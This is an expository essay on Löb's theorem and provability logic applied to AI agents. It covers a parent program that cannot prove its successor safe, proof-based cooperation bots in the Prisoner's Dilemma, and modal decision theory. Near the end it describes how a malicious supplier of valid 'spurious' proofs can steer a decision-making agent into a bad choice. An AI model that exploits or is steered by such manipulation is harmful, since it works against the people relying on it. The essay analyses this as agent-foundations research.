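The hydra game is an example. A hydra is a finite tree, and Hercules cuts off one of its heads at each turn. The hydra then grows copies of the part near the cut, so it usually gets much bigger, but Hercules always wins eventually, whichever heads he cuts. For any particular height h, PA proves that hydras of height h lose, but it doesn't prove that all hydras lose. PA does prove "for every h, PA proves that hydras of height h lose", so PA^+1 can derive the general statement using only uniform reflection. Adding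 the consistency of PA would not be enough, because the claim is that something eventually happens.

Suppose a procedure for lifting boats worked like this game. A parent reasoning in PA^+1, with the axioms about locks, could prove that the procedure always gets the boat to the top. Its successor, reasoning in PA, could not prove this, so it would leave the boat at the bottom unless it found another method. The successor would be able to prove less than the parent, even though the parent was supposed to build something more capable than itself.

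*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) says the obstacle rules out fully certifying a successor, and calls instead for approximate trust over a bounded horizon. The derivation supports a narrower conclusion. A parent can fully certify a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. It can also certify one that reasons in the same theory if the safety proof doesn't assume that whatever the successor proves is true.

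### Two failed repairs

If the criterion of action causes the trouble, perhaps a more generous criterion would avoid it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff examined two candidates.

The first is self-referential. Let ψ(b) satisfy

ψ(b) ↔ (φ(b) ∨ □ψ(b)),

and let every agent take b only after proving ψ(b). The idea is that an action is acceptable if it is safe, or if the agent can prove that it is acceptable, which means that it is safe or the agent can prove that it is acceptable, and so on. Presumably this regress has to end in actual safety somewhere. The parent now has no trouble with its successor, because the successor acts only when □ψ(b) is true, and □ψ(b) implies ψ(b) by definition.

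Unfortunately this also means that T proves □ψ(b) → ψ(b), so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(b) for every b, whether or not φ(b) is true. Opening both pairs of gates at once therefore meets the criterion as well as any other action. The fixed-point calculation gives the same result. Every ψ(b) on the right of the equivalence lies inside a box, so the solution is unique up to provable equivalence, and ⊤ is a solution. If φ(b) is false, ψ(b) reduces to Henkin's sentence, whose truth depends only on its own provability.

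The other repair counts boxes. It accepts an action that is safe, or provably safe, or provably provably safe, and so on for any finite number of levels. Let

χ(b) = φ(b) ∨ ∃k □ᵏφ(b),

where k is at least 1 and □ᵏ stands for k boxes in a row. One extra box ought to be harmless here. If the successor has proved □³φ(b), the parent can conclude □⁴φ(b), which still satisfies the criterion. But the successor needs only a proof of χ(b), and such a proof may leave open which number of boxes is the right one. All the parent then knows is □(φ(b) ∨ ∃k □ᵏφ(b)). It can't turn this into φ(b) ∨ ∃k □ᵏφ(b), because that would again require it to infer the truth of a sentence from its provability. The parent ends up with one level more than its own criterion covers, and the parent's parent would have two.

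Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* presents a simpler form of the same gap, suggested by Cameron Freer. A machine might prove A ∨ □A without proving A, □A or A with any larger number of boxes in front. The table of worlds gives an example, where A is the consistency statement ¬□⊥. At world 0, □¬□⊥ is true, and at every higher world ¬□⊥ is true, so PA proves ¬□⊥ ∨ □¬□⊥. But PA proves neither half, nor ¬□⊥ with more boxes in front, because ¬□⊥ with k boxes in front fails at world k.

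Telling the machine to ignore boxes altogether doesn't work either. GL proves the second incompleteness theorem, □¬□⊥ → □⊥. Removing the outer box on each side leaves ¬□⊥ → ⊥, which amounts to the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem explains both failures. Suppose the parent and successor both reason in T and take an action b when they prove that it meets some criterion χ(b). The parent can infer χ(b) from "the successor proved χ(b)" only if T proves □χ(b) → χ(b), and by Löb's theorem T then proves χ(b) itself. The inference therefore works for every action only if every action meets the criterion. Every action does meet the self-referential criterion, so the parent can trust the successor, but the criterion is worthless. The inference fails for the criterion that counts boxes because some actions don't meet it.

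One way to avoid this problem is to treat changes to an agent's own code as a separate class of action. An action on the outside world must provably reach G, but an action on the code need only lead to a program that acts on proofs of this same two-part criterion. The parent can verify the second part by reading the successor's code, without inferring that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reject this approach because an agent's hardware is part of the world. A program forbidden to make some change to itself could build a separate machine that makes the change. It also isn't clear which half of the rule should apply to a new processor plugged into the lock's controller.

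### Four kinds of trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff list four properties they would like a self-modifying agent to have. Each involves a step from "provable" to "true", but some are harder to achieve than others.

*Indefinitely tiling trust* is the property missing from the towers, an endless line of approved successors whose theories never fall below some fixed strength.

A theory T has *reflectively coherent quantified belief* if it proves ∀n A(n) whenever it proves that each of A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on has a proof in T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could have this property for every A. Weaver showed that no consistent theory of the relevant kind does. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove ∀n □A(n) by cases. If n does not code such a proof, the calculation that checks this is itself a proof of A(n). If n does code one, T is inconsistent and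 proves everything, including A(n). A reflectively coherent T would therefore prove ∀n A(n), which states that T is consistent.

*Reflective trust* is an agent's trust in its own future proofs. An agent may have a short proof that a certain algorithm would write out a proof of A, even though the proof of A is too long for any computer to produce. It would be reasonable for the agent to act on A anyway, but its criterion for action requires the proof of A itself.

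*Naturalistic trust* covers conclusions that an agent finds in its environment. Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in T. The assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in T, but it can't infer A from the report. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass.

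Letting □A license every action that A licenses handles the simplest forms of reflective and naturalistic trust, because the machine no longer has to infer A from □A. This change doesn't solve the coherence problem, where the machine has ∀n □A(n) but the rule requires □∀n A(n), and it doesn't handle the disjunction A ∨ □A. Weaver covers these cases too by adding a predicate for "assertible". In the enlarged theory, one can prove that every theorem is assertible, and "A is assertible" licenses the same actions as A, but one can't in general infer A from "A is assertible". Approving a successor's future actions in advance required a further construction.

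The essay *escaping the loebian obstacle* argues that there is no obstacle. An agent that acts on its own proofs must believe, outside its formal logic, that the logic is sound, so it should also trust proofs in that logic from any other source. This seems right about the assistant, and a rule that accepts □A in place of A is one way to build the belief into a machine. But the parent in the lock has to prove a general statement about its successor before it hands over the valves, and it can't use a belief held outside T as a step in that proof. Adding the belief as an axiom produces T^+1, but the problem returns if the successor has the same axiom.

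### Why not check each proof?

The parent could fall back on Weaver's easier case, in which the successor thinks but doesn't act, and check each proof itself. Checking a proof of φ(b) gives the parent φ(b) directly, so it doesn't need reflection. Löb's theorem restricts what T can prove about its proofs in general, but it doesn't stop the parent from using a specific proof it has checked.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an existing system of this kind, an interpreter that can modify the rules by which it runs programs. A person, a search procedure or a language model proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. In one example, the change lets a number act as a function that multiplies its arguments, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The checker admits this change because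 a proof in Lean shows that it only extends what the interpreter did before. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The admission policy can also change, but only through another checker one level up.

A parent that checks every proof learns about each action before it happens, which conflicts with the Vingean principle. It also couldn't keep up with a successor that has to act faster than the parent can read. *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make. From how it searched the tree of possible games, they formed an abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively towards that end, and they relied on that belief.

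Moving the checker into the successor doesn't avoid the problem either. The parent can prove that the checker accepts only valid T-proofs, which is line (1). To get line (3), the parent must also prove that the conclusions of those proofs are true. In Amin's system, people outside the system supply this step by trusting the checker. A change that replaced the checker for all future changes would need some justification for trusting the new one.

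A programmer who verifies software might prefer successors that are easy to reason about. The programmer can divide the states of the world into finitely many regions, work out which regions the successor could move between, and check that none of its paths leads to a flood. This proof depends on how the successor works and doesn't assume that its reasoning is sound. The approach suits many real programs, but it is less convincing for the first agent's millionth descendant, which may use design principles that nobody understood when the first agent was written. The first agent could know only that each agent along the way approved only safe successors, and Löb's theorem obstructs this kind of general argument.

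In the lock example, the parent rejects a successor that follows the parent's own rule because it cannot prove that the rule is safe to follow. This obstacle is different from undecidability. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves, with a check in Lean, that no program that always halts can accept exactly those updates that improve an agent. For any gate that always halts, the paper constructs an update that computes the gate's verdict on it, then does well if rejected and badly if accepted. But the lock program does not have to accept every good successor, and even a gate that rejects everything makes no unsafe choices.

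### When the order of search matters

Even when all agents reason in PA, Löb's theorem sometimes lets them trust their successors. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, infinitely many agents, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, each choose whether to continue, quit or explode. Quitting is worth 0 and exploding is worth −10. If agent n continues, it receives 2⁻ⁿ plus the value of the next agent's choice. The best outcome is for all of them to continue, which is worth 2¹⁻ⁿ to agent n. Each agent has a finite list of possible values. Starting with the highest, it looks for a proof that some action achieves at least that value, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

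Suppose agent n+1 begins by looking for a proof that exploding pays at least some amount greater than −10. It won't find one, but if PA were inconsistent, it would, and it would then explode. PA can't prove that this won't happen, so agent n can't prove that continuing pays more than −9. If its list contains any payoff above −9 and no greater than 0, it will prove that quitting pays at least that much and will quit, even though the next agent would not have exploded.

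Now suppose every agent first looks for a proof that continuing yields some amount a little below 2¹⁻ⁿ. Let X be the statement that all the agents continue. If PA proves X, it also proves that continuing yields the required amount, so every agent's first search succeeds and X is true. PA can prove this conditional, □X → X, so by Löb's theorem it proves X, and all the agents continue. Trust fails again if any agent has to consider exploding before it reaches a correct statement about continuing.

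## Programs that cooperate by proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The agents that all continue share a goal, but Löb's theorem can also produce cooperation between programs whose authors have conflicting interests, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

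### Letting the players read each other's code

Vladimir Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation, version 2* describes a variant of the game in which each player submits a program to play for them. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could have done better by submitting a different program against the same opposing program.

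A program can choose its move by running its opponent's program and then making the same move. But if the opponent does the same, each program runs a copy of the other, which runs a copy of the first, and so on, so neither ever outputs a move.

J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee found a way to cooperate that avoids this regress, and Moshe Tennenholtz published it again in 2004. Their program, now usually called CliqueBot, cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A program can contain a description of its own code by a standard trick, the programming counterpart of Gödel's diagonal lemma. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits one gets at most 1, and the pair of CliqueBots is therefore in equilibrium. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Tennenholtz showed that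 in any game, code comparison can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold that player down to.

To cooperate using CliqueBot, the players must agree in advance on the program's exact text. Arbital's *Modal combat* notes that adding a comment to one CliqueBot's code makes two of them defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls this approach brittle and describes later work as a search for a more robust one.

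### FairBot

Let X(Y) stand for the sentence "X cooperates with Y". FairBot, or FB, ignores how its opponent's code is written and looks for a proof about what the code does:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. No ordinary program can follow this rule exactly, because if no proof exists, the search never ends and the program never defects. In Arbital's version, the programs therefore have a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a search would ever succeed. Programs that only search for proofs up to a fixed length don't need the oracle, and Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for them.

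Suppose two people write FairBots independently and in different programming languages. Let p be "the first cooperates with the second" and q be "the second cooperates with the first". From the two source codes, PA can prove

p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

Now let r be p ∧ q. If PA proves r, then it proves p and it proves q, so □p and □q are true, and by the equivalences q and p are true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □r → r. By Löb's theorem, it proves r. Each program therefore has a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

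The chain of worlds gives the same answer. At world 0 both boxes are true, so p and q are true. Since p and q are true at every world below world 1, both boxes are true there too, and the same reasoning applies to each higher world. The programs don't have to use the same theory. If the second FairBot looks for its proofs in PA+1, its equation becomes q ↔ □(¬□⊥ → p), and p and q are still true at every world.

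Slepnev gave the first proof that programs can cooperate in this way. An early write-up, *AI cooperation in practice*, published under the name Cousin it, starts with a program that has no opponent. The program looks for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds such a proof. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0. The program returns 1 because its code guarantees that if there is a proof of "this program returns 1", the sentence is true.

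Slepnev's program cooperated if it found a proof that both players would make the same move, so its rule was p ↔ □(p ↔ q), where p is its own cooperation and q the opponent's. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this program is FairBot under another description. Substituting □q for p on the right gives □(□q ↔ q), which is equivalent to □q by Löb's axiom. So □q solves the equation, and by the fixed-point theorem it is the only solution.

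FairBot is also unexploitable if PA is sound, because it cooperates with X only when PA proves that X cooperates with it, and whatever a sound theory proves is true. Consistency would not be enough. For example, suppose an opponent cooperates only after finding a PA proof of 0 = 1. This opponent always defects, but a FairBot that used the consistent but unsound theory PA + □⊥ would cooperate with it.

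Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. A player who replaces one of them could get a payoff above 2 only by defecting while the remaining FairBot cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives the equilibrium in the same way. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) stress that the result was new in requiring no prior coordination between the players. Earlier constructions had required the programs to be identical or nearly so.

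Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Suppose two programs each cooperate *unless* they find a proof that the other will defect, a rule that looks more generous than FairBot's. Let d be "the first defects" and e be "the second defects". Then d ↔ □e and e ↔ □d, the same pair of equations as before, so PA proves d and e, and both programs defect. A comment on the November 2025 post *Comparing Payor and Löb* describes the general pattern, in which someone brings about a bad outcome because they believe it will happen, as harmful fatalism. A designer who relies on Löb's theorem must choose carefully which sentence a proof will make true.

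### PrudentBot

Against CooperateBot (CB), which cooperates with everyone, FairBot cooperates and gets 2. Defecting would have brought 3. Sparing a trusting partner may seem admirable, but CooperateBot's place in the game could just as well belong to a vending machine, and few people feel that they owe a vending machine anything. PrudentBot (PB) adds a second test that CooperateBot fails:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

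PrudentBot cooperates if it finds two proofs. The first, in PA, must show that the opponent will cooperate with it, as FairBot requires. The second must show that the opponent defects against DefectBot (DB), which always defects. PrudentBot looks for this proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. Like FairBot, PrudentBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will.

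We find the outcome of a match by working out the formula's truth values along the chain. If PA is sound, the value they settle on gives the program's actual move.

| Match | Equivalent to | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB against DB | □⊥ | true | false | false | defect |
| FB against CB | ⊤ | true | true | true | cooperate |
| PB against DB | □⊥ | true | false | false | defect |
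| PB against CB | □□⊥ | true | true | false | defect |
| PB against FB | ⊤ | true | true | true | cooperate |
| PB against PB | ⊤ | true | true | true | cooperate |

CooperateBot passes PrudentBot's first test at every world. It also cooperates with DefectBot, so the second test becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is true at worlds 0 and 1 but false from world 2 on, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3.

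In the match with FairBot, PB's second test depends on FairBot's formula against DefectBot, which is □⊥, so the test is □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥), which is trivially true. Only the first test is left, so PB(FB) is equivalent to □FB(PB), and FB(PB) is equivalent to □PB(FB). These equivalences have the same form as those for two FairBots, so both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot's formula against DefectBot is □⊥ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊤), which again reduces to □⊥. PrudentBot therefore passes its own second test, and the match against itself reduces to Henkin's equation, p ↔ □p, so it cooperates with itself.

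PrudentBot needs the condition ¬□⊥ in its second test to cooperate with itself. Without it, the test would be □¬X(DB). The weakened program's formula against DefectBot is still □⊥, so to cooperate with its own copy it would have to prove ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA. The formula □¬□⊥ is true only at world 0, so the two copies defect. The weakened program also defects against FairBot. In both matches the opponent would defect against DefectBot, but only because it would find no proof of ⊥, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists.

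DefectBot may seem an arbitrary choice of test case. In the discussion under *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post from March 2026, its author tried to do without it by asking what the opponent would do given a proof that PrudentBot itself cooperates, and what it would do given a proof that PrudentBot defects. With p for the program's own cooperation and q for the opponent's, the rule is

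p ↔ □(□p → q) ∧ □(□¬p → ¬q).

The program also fails against FairBot. There q is □p, so the second half of the rule requires a proof that □p and □¬p are not both true, which again amounts to proving the consistency of PA. If the assumption ¬□⊥ is added inside the second box, the program cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Once PA proves that the program cooperates, a proof that it defects could exist only if PA were inconsistent, so the second half of the rule holds whatever the opponent does. Testing the opponent against DefectBot avoids this problem because DefectBot always defects, so the condition on how the opponent responds to defection is never trivially true.

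Even the original PrudentBot can fail to cooperate if its proof system is too weak for its opponent. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program Z that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent will, so Z(X) ↔ □□X(Z). Like FairBot, Z cooperates with itself and is unexploitable if PA is sound. FairBot cooperates with Z, but PrudentBot also requires a proof in PA+1 that Z defects against DefectBot. Z's formula against DefectBot is □□⊥, which is true at world 1, so PA+1 can't refute it, and PrudentBot and Z defect against each other. A version of PrudentBot that looked for this second proof in PA+2 would cooperate with Z. FairBot therefore gets a higher payoff against Z than the original PrudentBot does, although Arbital describes PrudentBot as dominating FairBot.

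### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a specially constructed sentence L and the fact that PA proves □φ → □□φ. James Payor found the related result that if □(□x → x) → x is provable, so is x. Its proof takes six lines and needs neither a sentence like L nor that fact about PA.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
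3. □(□x → x) → x, by supposition.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by necessitation.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

We can also see why it holds by looking at worlds. Suppose line 3 is true everywhere but x is false at some world u. Then □(□x → x) is false at u, so some world v below u has □x true and x false. Since x is false at v, the same reasoning gives a world below v where x is false, which contradicts □x at v. The argument uses only worlds within two steps below u and doesn't depend on the chain having a bottom.

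*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* observes that the lemma holds in K, the weakest of the usual modal logics, and therefore in all its extensions. These include logics of knowledge with □x → x as an axiom. Löb's theorem fails in those logics because they prove □⊥ → ⊥ but not ⊥. For provability in PA, however, the lemma adds nothing new. Löb's axiom makes □(□x → x) equivalent to □x, so the supposition in line 3 amounts to □x → x, and the lemma becomes Löb's theorem.

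Andrew Critch used the lemma for groups in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*. Let A, B and C say that each of three agents cooperates, and let E be A ∧ B ∧ C. The agents may reason in different extensions of PA, with boxes □_A, □_B and □_C, and □_E φ means that all three theories prove φ. The first agent follows the rule

□_A(□_E E → E) → A

and the other two follow the same rule with their own boxes and letters. Together the rules imply □_E(□_E E → E) → E. Since necessitation and distribution hold for □_E, the lemma gives E, and everyone cooperates.

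A companion post, *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, describes the inner conditional as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, then it will. Each member joins after verifying that the group is trustworthy in this sense. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this route, against about eighteen for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. This route is no shorter if Löb's theorem is already available. For example, if three FairBots each look for a proof that the other two cooperate, they satisfy □E → E, where E is the statement that all three cooperate, and Löb's theorem then gives E directly.

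A reader of Critch's post noticed that □_E E → E is also true if there is no proof of E, so a member that could prove this absence would cooperate for no good reason. Payor replied that one can never prove it. That is true when all the members reason in PA, because PA doesn't prove any sentence to be unprovable in PA, but it can fail when their theories differ. In a group of two, suppose that A reasons in PA+1, the theory assigned to B is PA, and B always defects. E is then provably false, so a proof of E in B's theory would make PA inconsistent. A can rule this out, so it concludes that □_E E → E and cooperates with B even though B defects. When the members' theories differ in strength, everyone is therefore still guaranteed to cooperate if all follow the rule, but members may lose their protection against those who don't follow it.

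For two players who share a theory, Payor's version of the rule in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* is p ↔ □(□p → q). The program cooperates if it can prove that, if its own cooperation is provable, the opponent will cooperate. This rule is equivalent to FairBot's, p ↔ □q. If □q is true, then so is □(□p → q), and hence p. Conversely, p is equivalent to a boxed formula, so p implies □p and therefore □□p. By distribution, □□p and □(□p → q) together imply □q.

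Payor had hoped to reach cases that Löb's theorem doesn't cover, but conceded in a later comment that the mechanism echoes Löb's theorem. Payor was also partly motivated by a dislike of self-fulfilling proofs, and wanted agents that see that mutual cooperation is possible and then choose it, whereas the agents in a Löbian proof cooperate because it is provable that they will. Both rules define the same program, so they produce the same behavior. The lemma is still worth keeping because it assumes less about □, which may matter when □ means something other than provability, such as high probability.

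### From opponents to successors

Two FairBots obtain the proof they need from Löb's theorem, which also stops the lock program from trusting its successor. In the game, x is the statement that certain programs cooperate, and programmers can make □x → x true by writing those programs so that a proof of x leads to x. Löb's theorem then gives x. *Comparing Payor and Löb* notes that the theorem normally limits trust to what an agent already believes, but that an agent able to make a good belief come true can exploit it. For the parent in the lock, the relevant statement is φ(b), that action b leads to G or ∅. Its truth depends on water and gates, so no rule for responding to proofs can make it true.

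The parent also has to prove more than FairBot does. FairBot needs a proof of a single sentence about a program whose code it can read, and it acts once it finds that proof, without needing to prove that PA is reliable. The parent has to prove ∀b (□φ(b) → φ(b)) before the successor has found any proofs, and the statement has to cover every action the successor might take.

The obstacle reappears when someone must approve FairBot in advance. Suppose a parent reasons in PA and may build a player only after proving that no opponent will exploit it. To build FairBot, it must prove □X(FB) → X(FB) for every opponent X. When X is DefectBot, this is □⊥ → ⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove, so the parent must refuse. A parent in PA+1 could approve FairBot against DefectBot, but not against every opponent. A parent one step up the reflection tower, in PA^+1, could approve it against all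 of them. People who call FairBot unexploitable likewise rely on the soundness of PA, from outside the theory in which FairBot searches.

A parent and its successor can use the same method as the programs in the game to coordinate. Suppose the old lock program keeps control of the lower gates while the successor takes over the upper ones, and each will shut its gates if it finds a proof that the other will do the same. If each can read the other's code, then by Löb's theorem both will find such a proof and shut their gates. But the parent still has no proof that the valves the successor opens next won't flood the lock.

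## What holds of every modal agent, and why none is best

FairBot and PrudentBot choose their moves by checking what PA proves about the opponent. Many other programs do the same, and Barasz and colleagues define the whole class so that they can prove theorems about all its members at once.

For them an agent is any arithmetical formula X with one free variable, and X(Z) is the sentence that results from putting Z's code number in its place. X is a *modal agent of rank k* if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ, all of rank below k, and a formula φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) of GL, with every letter inside a box, such that for every agent Z

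PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

So X's move depends only on what PA proves about how the opponent treats X and a fixed list of simpler agents. The list is empty for agents of rank 0, which include CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot, with the formulas ⊤, ⊥ and □p. PrudentBot has rank 1, with only DefectBot on its list and the formula □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q). Requiring the listed agents to have lower rank prevents agents from endlessly testing their opponents against each other.

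The formula can also include letters for X's own move against Z, or for the simpler agents' moves against Z, without enlarging the class. These letters are also inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem can eliminate the one for X's move, and the simpler agents' formulas can replace the others.

### The two formulas settle the match

Suppose X plays Y, and write x for X(Y) and y for Y(X). Besides x and y, the formulas φ_X and φ_Y refer only to matches in which X or Y meets a simpler agent from the other's list. These matches have a lower total rank, so we can solve them first and replace their outcomes with sentences without letters. That leaves x ↔ φ_X(y) and y ↔ φ_Y(x). Substituting for y gives an equation for x in which every x on the right side is inside a box. By the fixed-point theorem, this equation has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. The solution has no letters, so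 we can read X's actual move off the high worlds of the chain, as before.

Call two agents behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they make the same move against it. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent always makes the same move against behaviourally equivalent opponents, however else their programs differ. This is because the agent's formula refers only to the opponent's moves, and GL lets us exchange provably equivalent sentences even inside boxes.

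CliqueBot is therefore not a modal agent. Consider a second program that has an extra comment in its code but, like the original CliqueBot, cooperates exactly when its opponent's text is that of the original. The two programs make the same moves against every opponent, but the original cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against the second program.

### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

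Barasz and colleagues prove that no formula of rank 0 can replace PrudentBot's test against DefectBot. If X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

CooperateBot always cooperates, so X(CB) is equivalent to φ(⊤). FairBot cooperates with X exactly when □X(FB) holds, so X(FB) is equivalent to φ(□X(FB)). If PA proves X(FB), it also proves □X(FB), which makes X(FB) equivalent to φ(⊤) as well. X therefore makes the same move against both, since in effect it can't distinguish a FairBot that provably cooperates from CooperateBot.

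The theorem requires a *proof* that X cooperates with FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if that proof exists. Consider an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that the opponent will, so that φ(p) is ¬□p. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with FairBot. But the statement that it cooperates with FairBot is equivalent to ¬□□⊥, which PA can't prove, so FairBot defects and the agent gets 0.

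This also explains why the March 2026 attempt to write PrudentBot without DefectBot failed. Its rule had rank 0, so any version that cooperated with FairBot had to cooperate with CooperateBot too.

### TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot

If any agent may take part, no modal agent is best, because for any program a player submits, some opponent cooperates with every program except that one. Modal opponents can't single out a program by its text, but they can still reward strange behaviour. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 points against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets only 1, because it and TrollBot defect against each other.

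A similar opponent exists for any two modal agents X and Y that ever make different moves against a modal agent. Suppose that X cooperates with W and Y defects against it. The sentence X(W) is true from some world n onwards, so PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → X(W). Now define Z by

Z(V) ↔ □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → V(W)).

Z cooperates with X but defects against Y, because a sound PA can't prove the false statement ¬□ⁿ⊥ → Y(W). If Y is the one that cooperates with W, we replace V(W) with ¬V(W) and choose a suitable n. Either way, X gets at least 2 points against Z and Y gets at most 1. The same argument works with X and Y exchanged, so each does better than the other against some opponent, and no modal agent dominates another.

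JustBot raises a different problem from TrollBot, because it has a weakness that no modal opponent can exploit. It contains a copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with *FairBot*. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two are behaviourally equivalent and every modal agent treats them alike. But a non-modal program can recognise FairBot's exact text, cooperate with it and defect against everyone else. Against this program, FairBot gets 2 points and JustBot gets 0. A ranking based only on matches between modal agents would therefore place JustBot level with FairBot, even though JustBot can be exploited and FairBot can't.

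WaitFairBot, written W_K for a chosen number K, causes trouble for any opponent that reasons in too weak a theory:

W_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W_K)).

Barasz and colleagues state that every modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with W_K once K is large enough. They only hint at the proof, but a short one follows from the chain of worlds. The first half of the rule makes W_K defect at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent's move at a world depends only on the worlds below it, so at world K, X makes the same move against W_K as against DefectBot. Once K is large enough, that move is defection. The conditional ¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W_K) is therefore false at world K, so the box is false at every higher world, and W_K defects.

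A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1) ignores worlds 0 to K and reaches mutual cooperation with the same W_K, but it fails against a WaitFairBot with a larger K. Using a stronger theory lets an agent cooperate with more WaitFairBots, but no modal agent that defects against DefectBot can cooperate with all of them.

Barasz and colleagues nevertheless think PrudentBot is good enough for the modal agents one might expect to meet. Some of these, like DefectBot, ignore predictions about their opponents, while others, like FairBot, respond to them sensibly. TrollBot and JustBot seem unlikely to arise naturally. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether anyone can turn this judgement into a precise and useful definition of optimality.

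### Choosing among outcomes

The same language can describe an agent that faces a decision rather than an opponent. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Slepnev proposed using the language to restate updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent considers what would logically follow if its program chose each action. Fallenstein then developed the modal version.

Suppose there are finitely many actions and finitely many outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Let aᵢ mean that the agent takes action i, and uⱼ that outcome j occurs. A decision problem is a list of formulas specifying which outcome follows from which action. A decision theory is a list of formulas specifying which action the agent takes, with every uⱼ inside a box. The world may run the agent, but the agent can only prove things about the world, because otherwise they could run each other forever. As in a match, the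 fixed-point theorem determines both the action and the outcome.

Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and goes through the actions in a fixed order, looking for a PA proof of aᵢ → uⱼ. It takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds none, it tries the next-best outcome, and if it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action. Like FairBot, it needs a halting oracle. Unlike the lock program, it prefers some outcomes to others.

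### Proofs about actions never taken

The conditional aᵢ → uⱼ is true whenever the agent doesn't take action i, whatever would have happened if it had. This can mislead an agent that trusts the first relevant proof it sees. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first noticing the danger. It describes an agent that checks a proof supplied from outside and takes the action the proof shows to be best. A malicious supplier can give this agent a valid proof that leads it to a bad choice.

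For example, suppose the agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let S be "taking the five yields 5, and taking the ten yields 0". If the supplier looks for a proof of S and finds one, the agent takes the five. Both halves of S are then true, the second only because the agent does not take the ten. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. The supplier therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes the five.

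Modal UDT's order of search prevents the simplest failures of this kind. If PA proved that the agent won't take action i, it would prove that action i leads to the best outcome. The agent's search would then succeed at the first level, and since PA is sound, the action it took really would lead to the best outcome.

But the danger returns if the payoff depends on what PA can prove. In a problem that Fallenstein constructed, taking the five always yields 5. Taking the ten yields 0 if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and 10 otherwise. Suppose the agent checks the ten before the five at each level.

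| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conditional found | ten → 10 | five → 10 | five → 5 |
| Action | takes the ten | takes the five | takes the five |
| Payoff | 0 | 5 | 5 |

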